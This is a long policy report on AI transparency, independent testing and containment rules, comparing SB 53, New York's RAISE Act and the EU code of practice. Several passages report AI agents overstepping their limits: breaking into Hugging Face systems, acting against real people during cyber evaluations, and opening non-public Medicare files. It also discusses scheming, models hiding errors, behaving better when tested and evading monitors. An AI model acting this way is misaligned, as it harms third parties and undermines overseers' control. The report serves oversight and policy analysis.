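# Transparency, Independent Testing and Containment Rules for Powerful AI Systems: What Each Would Require in Practice

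## What do the three norms ask for?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long office tasks. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. Governments, researchers and these developers have proposed many rules for developing and using the models, and most are versions of three norms. A transparency norm requires a developer to disclose specified facts about a model, its risks or its incidents, to the public or to an authority. A testability norm requires that parties independent of the developer can examine a system well enough to reach their own findings. A containment norm requires that a system's actions, and any copies of the system, stay within limits set in advance.

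Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, so a containment norm has to cover theft and leaks as well as conduct.

A transparency norm can be specific. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists facts about a training run that has not yet finished: where the computing clusters are, who owns them, what powers them and how much computing power each has; the physical, personnel and cybersecurity precautions; and which internal teams and outside bodies will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how many weeks or months. An official could confirm most of these facts by visiting sites and reading some contracts.

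A recent example of testability is OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see, as each evaluation requires, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and versions of models saved partway through training, and may talk to the engineers responsible.

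The containment example is a set of ten voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026 by three US agencies, the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The practices are for organisations that train or evaluate agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. (The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean AI, without implying superhuman ability.) Under the practices, operators should give an agent only the access its task needs, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They should let it reach only approved network destinations, through a monitored gateway, and should watch any channel through which it could copy model weights.

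### The four forms of a norm

All three examples are voluntary, but the same requirement can be written as a pledge, a technical standard, a law or a treaty.

In 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company publicly promised to put internal controls on its models, empower a team to run those controls, have an external auditor evaluate both, and have a board committee oversee the arrangement. No statute backs these promises, but the Cato Institute argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks them, because they are public. Cato also complains that the companies' duties are clear while the government's role is not, particularly when officials may step in.

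A technical standard sets out how to do something in enough detail that an engineer can follow it and an auditor can check the result. It usually binds nobody until a contract or a law refers to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk date from before frontier AI and address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. The paper also warns that frontier developers' newer practices often fit badly with established risk management, and may even undermine it.

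A law binds developers whether or not they agree to it. California's SB 53 is one such law, and Britain may soon have another. In October 2026, ministers announced amendments to a pending cybersecurity bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine, in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, noted that the scheme's success will depend on which organisations it covers and what counts as "frontier". Treaties bind states, which must then bind their own companies. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists bilateral and multilateral agreements among existing proposals, alongside licensing schemes and pauses on development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to speed up work on verification technology first, arguing that states that distrust each other will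 need it before they can agree to anything.

A developer can set out the same safety practices in both a voluntary policy and a document tied to legal requirements. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold is not deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI has since published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The two documents can use different definitions of catastrophic risk, and only the governance framework depends on legal thresholds of computing power. OpenAI can change the voluntary policy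 on its own, but any change to the governance framework still has to meet the law.

### Three questions for any norm

Whatever form a norm takes, its effectiveness depends on whether two inspectors could agree on a developer's compliance, whether anyone could detect a breach, and whether a breach has consequences.

The test of agreement goes back at least to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It advised developers to define each risk threshold by things a tester can observe, and precisely enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information" would reach the same verdict on a model. The government conceded that evaluation was too young a science for this to work completely. No set of predefined tests would catch every identified risk reliably enough, so assessors might also have to weigh expert forecasts and odd findings from exploratory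 work. This makes the thresholds somewhat less precise, since two inspectors can interpret the same odd finding differently.

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors show the problem with leaving terms undefined. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match a promise by Anthropic, a rival developer, to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access close to an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the November agreements and praised the choice of assessors, but held that the access fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI had offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and had tied the offer to its White House commitments without mentioning the pledge. Two honest inspectors could read the published wording and disagree about whether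 "some" is close enough to an employee's access. A list of the systems and records that a research engineer can open, marked to show which ones the assessor can open too, would leave much less room for disagreement.

The US agencies defined a control incident more precisely, but their definition still leaves room for disagreement. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" is fairly clear. An event falls outside the definition if the operator told the agent to do it or an attacker slipped an instruction into something the agent read, and good logs should show whether either happened. Whether an action is "significant" is a matter of judgement. The agencies also define a near-miss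 as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one, which would require inspectors to agree on the risk of an incident that never happened.

A norm can be clear and still be easy to break without detection. Leaving a fact out of a report, for example, produces no visible sign. Detection looks more promising for containment, because an agent has to act to leave its limits. The US agencies suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has reached somewhere it should not be. But the operator owns the canaries and has the most reason to keep a breach quiet, so unless it also has a duty to report what they detect, no one else will know.

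Consequences in 2026 range from none to a lawsuit. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a model. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The state's attorney general alleges that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

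### Where the norms apply in the life of a model

A model goes through training, testing, internal deployment (use inside the company that made it), release and then updates, though these stages overlap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' safety frameworks, describes evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

Containment matters most during training, when the developer knows least about how the model will behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate a model from other systems. OpenAI tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to escape, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to customers. Transparency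 can also start during training, as the list of cluster locations and evaluation plans shows, and so can outside testing. METR is to examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that no such run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

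Testers used to mostly ask models questions and count refusals. That is no longer enough for agents, which may behave well in a single exchange but badly over a long task. The Business Standard article *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes developers testing models throughout development for this reason. Testing agents involves all three norms, because testers need information about the model, access to it, and a secure environment that contains any dangerous behavior.

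Internal deployment is the stage outsiders see least. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their best models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release; Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Rules that begin at release miss this period, when staff are already using the model for practical work and it has more access than it had in the sandbox. OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A transparency norm for this stage would require a developer to tell somebody what such monitoring finds.

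At release the developer normally publishes a system card, its report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Outside testing usually happens around this time too, and is often voluntary. UK AISI gets models before deployment under voluntary agreements, but in September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. The following month, the Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that testing of the latest generation was under way, though the minister cautioned that nobody who relies on another country's technology can count on permanence. Containment after release depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. A developer that keeps them and sells access can still monitor the model and switch it off, but once the weights are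 published, no limit on copies can be enforced.

A norm that applies only to "new models" would miss updates to existing ones. The UK government's 2023 list recommended a fresh risk assessment after further training or any other substantial change, such as giving a model access to new tools. Those tools may let a model that could only produce text take actions, even if its weights are unchanged.

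Over three years, concern has shifted towards the earlier stages of this sequence. On 27 October 2023, days before a summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a list of nine safety processes, including outside evaluation, incident sharing and the protection of weights, and stressed that none was mandatory. Six companies published their own policies the same day at its request, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments, including to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". Some of this entered law and official codes in 2025, when California passed SB 53, whose implementation *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines, and the EU introduced a code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the summer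 of 2026, agents under test repeatedly acted against outside systems. On 12 October the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The 2023 list had already warned that training a high-risk system could do harm if the model leaked, but the worry then was mostly about people stealing a model, and by 2026 it also covered what the model might do before anyone released it. The institute says it does not seek to mandate anything, and hopes that agreed best practice could later inform formal standards.

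### Why none of the norms works alone

Before a later summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) published an update on how well it was keeping its Bletchley and Seoul commitments. The update may be entirely accurate, but readers without access to the company have little means of checking it. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded UK AISI, argued for outside testing in an interview for The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". According to Business Standard, companies were still doing much of this evaluation themselves in November 2026.

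Testers depend on disclosure. Apollo Research is sending six people into OpenAI for four months to assess claims including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo cannot establish that by questioning the model, so it needs the company's records. It also depends on OpenAI when it publishes. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These terms are decent by the field's standards, but they still give the developer some control over what the public learns.

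Testers need containment as much as developers do. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of the task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, so the public lost part of its independent testing for some weeks because of a weakness in containment. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes UK AISI made before resuming most of its work around the start of October: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs them.

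## What would developers have to disclose, to whom and how soon?

Disclosure rules for frontier AI cover four kinds of information: a developer's standing policies on risk, such as its safety framework; facts about a model, including its capabilities, testing and safeguards; incidents in which something went wrong or nearly did; and how the developer uses its models internally.

These disclosures should not all go to the same people. A policy should be public because it is a promise, and outsiders need its wording to notice when the developer departs from it. Most facts about a model can also be public, at least in summary, except details that would help someone misuse it, such as the exact method a tester used to get past its safeguards. An incident report should go to an authority first, since it may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Once the weakness is fixed, there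 is much less reason to keep the report secret. Internal use is a harder case. A public summary reveals little, but the details can expose research plans and monitoring systems, so they are better suited to a regulator.

California, New York and the EU have split the information roughly this way, but the two states keep incidents from the public for longer than this reasoning supports.

### Why California chose disclosure

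SB 53 is an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into requirements officials can monitor and enforce, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. The state decided to collect information that later policy could use, rather than restrict what models can do. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on the phrase "trust but verify".

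Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, explain the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims, and the accumulated evidence informs the next law.

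SB 53 itself requires little outside checking of what developers disclose. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final text only requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties and how far they were involved in assessing a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That slightly understates the law, which also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes.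 But the developer writes that framework, and a vague one commits it to very little.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to make good choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials decide which incident reports need attention first. The three regimes differ on all of these.

### What the three texts require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two thresholds and applies to models developed, deployed or operated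 at least partly in the state.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of the American figure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers may show compliance with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

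California's revenue test has the opposite weakness, because a well-funded company with few customers could train the most capable model in the state without having to publish a framework. It would still have to produce a basic report on each released model and report incidents, though the statute's penalty clause names only large developers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company tell before training whether the law will cover it.

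#### Policies and model reports

The American frameworks cover the same ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and the risks of internal use. A Californian developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, while a New York developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York has also created an office inside its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The difference in wording may matter because that office could specify how much detail is enough.

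The EU code's written requirements are more demanding. In its framework, a provider must state the criteria it uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable and the safeguards it would need at each risk tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, but the provider must state its assumptions. The estimate gives officials some warning, and they can later compare it with what happened.

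Both states also require a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing all this satisfies the requirement. In the EU, the provider must carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and then reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models.

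#### Incidents and deadlines

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. The definition covers:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

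A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would not trigger a report under the first item until somebody got hurt. The EU's list of serious incidents is broader. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, it includes deaths, serious physical or mental harm, irreparable disruption of critical infrastructure, and major cybersecurity breaches such as the removal of a model's weights, so the theft would count even if nobody got hurt.

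The deadlines also differ in length and starting point. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York allows 72 hours, which under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) begin when the developer determines that an incident occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The reasonable-belief trigger stops a company from delaying its report by putting off a determination. The EU code allows between 2 and 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

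| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the duties behind it have applied since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, with a link to New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
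| Policies | Public framework, reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days with reasons | Same, but "in detail" | Framework notified to the AI Office, with a log of changes |
| Facts about a model | Public report at or before release | Same | Report to the AI Office |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, every three months by default | Same; the state must agree to any other schedule | Model report describes past and expected use, including use in developing other models |
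| Incidents | Four kinds, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | Same four | Broader; includes major cybersecurity breaches |
| First report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Within the 2 to 15 days |
| Later reports | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Every 4 weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
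| What the public learns of incidents | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | Reports fall under the AI Act's confidentiality rules |

New York also requires large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its owners and three points of contact, and it must pay a share of the new office's costs. Both states may also let a developer follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting scheme instead of their own, but New York would still require a copy of every report.

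A short deadline gets officials a report quickly, but the developer may not know much yet. The EU code deals with this by requiring follow-up reports, the last of which covers the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and the corrective action. California's form has four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. That might be enough to raise an alarm, but it gives officials little help in deciding whether two reports from different companies describe the same underlying fault.

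Reports will be easy to prioritize as long as only catastrophes qualify, since there should be very few and all of them will be urgent. But officials won't see the smaller failures they could learn from before a catastrophe. If California also required reports of less serious incidents, its Office of Emergency Services would need a way to rank the reports, and it would need staff who could understand them. The office must review reports from developers but can ignore those from the public.

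### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Would it have learned sooner under any of the three regimes?

If each regime applied in full and the agent ran on a model above the computing threshold, the first question under the American definition would be whether anyone died or suffered bodily injury. Opening files does not normally injure anyone, so the items on stolen weights and loss of control would not apply. The event also did not cause the kind of damage that counts as a catastrophe.

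The remaining category is deception, and its wording is hard to apply. The agent must have deceived OpenAI, its developer, so getting into a third party's files would not be enough unless the agent also hid what it was doing from OpenAI's monitoring. Even then, OpenAI could ask whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". One engineer might say it did, because a model that evades monitoring to enter a government system could do the same to a power grid, while another might say that reading some files on a health portal shows no such risk. The exception for tests is also unclear. It covers only tests designed to elicit this deceptive behaviour, so it would not cover an agent that strayed from its task during an ordinary exercise, but whether it covers a test of hacking skill could be disputed.

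On the most natural reading, neither state would have required a report. The EU code is more likely to apply because its list includes major cybersecurity breaches, but whether this breach was major presumably depends on what the files contained and what the agent did with them. The US agencies' voluntary definition, which includes "significant uninstructed actions", would cover the event most easily, provided nobody had told the agent to open the files.

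If the event did qualify, the deadline would depend on what OpenAI knew and when. If it discovered the incident on the day it happened, New York's 72 hours would have run out on 21 June, the EU code's five days for a major cybersecurity breach on 23 June, and California's 15 days on 3 July. If it discovered the incident only while searching old logs, a report on 10 September could have been on time. That report would meet California's deadline if the discovery came on or after 26 August, and New York's if it came on or after 7 September. An engineer may see an odd log entry in June and understand it in August, and it is unclear under California's text which of these is the discovery. New York's "reasonable belief" standard gives a court more guidance, though the court would still have to decide how much the log entry had revealed.

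The harder problem is who receives the report. A timely report would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU. California may pass reports to its legislature and governor, appropriate state agencies and the federal government, but foreign governments are not on the list. New York may share them with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The 24-hour rule directs developers to the appropriate authority for the incident, but only when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. None of the incident rules set out here requires the developer to tell the organisation whose files its agent opened. If the aim is to let victims protect themselves, that is a serious gap, which a simple duty to notify the affected party would fill.

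### Use inside the company

If the agent was running inside OpenAI rather than for a customer, California might have learned of the event another way, through the quarterly summary of risk from internal use. It is unclear whether the summary would have included it, because SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but doesn't specify what an assessment should examine. The developer may also propose a different schedule, which needs the state's agreement in New York but only has to be reasonable in California. The public report is due when a model becomes available to third parties, so a model used only inside the company may never get one.

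*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what these reports should contain, starting by redefining an internal model. Many earlier definitions covered only systems exclusive to the developer. The paper's definition covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, evaluating other models, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. This seems right, because selling access to a model doesn't make it any safer to give that model access to the training pipeline.

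They then list questions about the models' capabilities, their use, the safeguards on them and the company's governance of them. For developers unwilling to answer everything, four take priority:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees one?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- Which safety measures are in place?
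- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is perhaps the most useful because its answer is a number. A statement such as "We maintain strong human oversight" could describe almost any company, but if the share of reviewed changes fell from 90 per cent to 40 per cent in a quarter, a regulator would know what to ask about next.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a high-level report for the public and a fuller one for regulators or trusted evaluators. Both would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but it can miss short periods of internal use. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for weeks before announcing it, and those weeks could fall between two quarterly reports. The requirement to report significant changes would catch such a case only if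 the developer judged the change significant. As one remedy, they discuss requiring an update whenever something invalidates the developer's last safety case. The developer would then have a specific document to judge changes against, although a loosely written safety case would be hard to invalidate.

### What developers disclose today

When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, supports this finding. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models are like and how people use them. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may come from a harder test, since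 the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. The spread between companies is more informative, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney scoring 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, and a company that is may have more to lose from disclosure.

An index like this measures how much a company publishes, not whether the information is true or relevant to catastrophic risk. A developer could gain points by documenting its training data thoroughly while saying nothing about an agent that had escaped its sandbox.

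Companies choose what to publish about their internal use of AI. Anthropic has said that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, and that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before wide internal deployment. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Charnock and colleagues reasonably take such statements as evidence that more disclosure is feasible, but readers cannot tell what the companies left out. METR learned more in its first cross-company assessment of internal deployment because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

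In many countries, a developer that wanted to report an incident would not know where to send the report. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Trade secrets, attackers and paperwork

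Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some information private. If a company published the share of its computing power devoted to internal research, for example, a rival could infer that a large new model is on the way. The rival might then hurry, which would make everyone less safe. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing such figures in less precise form, or after a delay, and giving the exact ones to a regulator.

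Both American laws allow developers to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator in 2029 can still read what the company redacted in 2026. But the developer initially decides what to redact, and neither law requires routine checks on whether redactions were necessary. A regulator that checked a few redactions each year would probably deter most abuse.

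The worry about attackers is stronger, but it applies to some facts far more than to others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model tends to behave, from safeguards that catch specific violations. Publishing the principles a company uses to train its model rarely exposes a weakness, but publishing the design of its monitoring system could show an outsider, or the model itself, how to avoid being caught. Developers should therefore share monitoring details with only a few people, over secure channels. SB 53 already limits access to internal-use reports to officials with a specific need to know, and exempts both those reports and incident reports from public records requests.

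Sharing information with the right outsiders can also make a system harder to attack. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. These cases support tiered disclosure, but they are not evidence for publishing everything.

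Secrecy also creates safety risks. If one company's agent finds a way out of a common type of sandbox, every other company using that type needs to know within days, and an anonymised summary the following year would come too late. The American laws let officials share reports with other parts of government but don't set up a fast way to warn other developers. A short technical alert without the company's name would protect most of the company's interests.

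The complaint about paperwork is the hardest to answer, because some of the required information, such as which languages a model supports, does nothing for safety. Charnock and colleagues also warn, citing METR, that a company required to publish unfavourable findings has a reason not to look for them. Confidential reporting to a regulator reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because the regulator may also act on the findings.

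Standard formats help with part of this. In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for serious incident reports, saying that it would promote consistent reporting, according to MLex (2025). If every developer answers the same questions in the same units, a blank or evasive answer stands out, and officials can follow one company over time or compare two. Developers may also disclose only what the template asks for. Regulators can limit that by revising the questions after each serious incident, starting with whatever the last reports left out. Developers can still give false answers on a good form. The American laws do little about this beyond prohibiting materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Employees might expose a false answer, and SB 53 protects those who report dangers or violations, but the RAISE Act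 has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

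## What access does an independent tester need?

Apart from a whistleblower, an outsider who can examine the model is the person most likely to catch a false answer on a disclosure form. Anyone with a subscription can learn a few things about the model, but a tester working in the developer's office can learn far more. That access also puts more of the developer's secrets at risk.

### From the public product to the training records

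A tester who has only the public product can learn what an ordinary user can get from it, including whether the safeguards hold when the user means harm. This access requires almost nothing extra from the developer, since customers already have it. But the tester can't tell from a refusal alone whether the model is unable to help with a dangerous task or is able to but has been trained to decline. The developer may also ban the tester's account, because a thorough tester's questions look a lot like an attacker's.

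A "helpful-only" model, a version with its refusals removed, resolves much of the ambiguity, especially if the developer also switches off the filters around it. Testers can then see what the model can do, which matters because someone may later find a way past the refusals. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post advising developers on testing, treats this access as the minimum they should give outside evaluators.

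When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, it received helpful-only models, prototypes of unreleased safeguards and the company's internal policy on what counts as misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI also switched off particular safeguards on request. Switching off one layer of protection shows a tester how much the others prevent, whereas attacking all the layers together shows only whether the combination works. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Real attackers would not have had this access, so the reports don't show how easily an outsider could have found the same vulnerabilities.

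The main drawback of this level of access is the risk to security. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. The company attributed the incidents to a combination of the test configurations, the surrounding controls and the models' growing abilities. A developer therefore has good reason to ask how a tester will contain a model before handing over a version with fewer safeguards.

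The next level is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which many models produce while working towards an answer. It helps a tester judge why a model did something. An agent that deletes a log file may have misread its instructions or may be hiding a mistake, and the action looks the same either way. The reasoning is evidence but not proof, since a model may not write down everything that influenced its answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the cross-company assessment of internal models, all four developers supplied raw chains of thought. This text is commercially sensitive because a rival could use it to train a model that reasons in the same way. A monitor's reasoning is also sensitive for security, because UK AISI read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models to find weaknesses faster, and an attacker could do the same.

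Fine-tuning means training a model further on a chosen set of examples. A tester can use it to check whether the model lacks an ability or the prompts failed to bring it out, and how much training it takes to undo the safeguards. The second check is especially important if the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune the model. The tester can work on the developer's servers, so the weights can stay there, but somebody must guard or delete the altered model, which may be more dangerous than the original.

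A tester with access to the weights and to the activity inside the model as it runs can look for causes that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. Some evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Signs of that recognition inside the model would be a reason to distrust a clean result. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will analyse model internals in this way. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole product, so a developer should insist that this work happens on its own machines. Internal activity may also reveal the model's architecture, which developers guard closely.

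Recent incidents have made the last level, training records and staff, the most important. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model will be insufficient to assess scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It proposes "training-run assessments", which examine versions saved partway through training, the tasks the model practised on, the signals that rewarded it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, if engineers noticed that a model had learned to hide its errors during training, they may have removed the habit or taught the model to hide its errors better, and the finished model could look the same either way. Apollo intends to run these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard, but its argument doesn't depend on who runs them.

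A developer's staff know which records exist and can explain those that an outsider would misread. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The main drawback for the developer is losing some secrecy, since training methods are among the things rivals most want to learn.

A tester doesn't always need all of this. Training records add little when the question is whether a customer can get dangerous biological advice from a chatbot, but they are essential for checking a developer's claim that training gave the model no incentive to deceive. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that access be proportionate to the question and the risk, and that the tester set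 out its needs before testing begins.

### Deadlines, computing power and choice of tests

Deep access is of little use to a tester who has only a few days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It narrowed its assessment to fit but then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and that he expects this to get worse.

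Testers have also had trouble getting information. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face breach, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had worked from partial evidence on the first two visits, and a less careful team might not have noticed the gaps.

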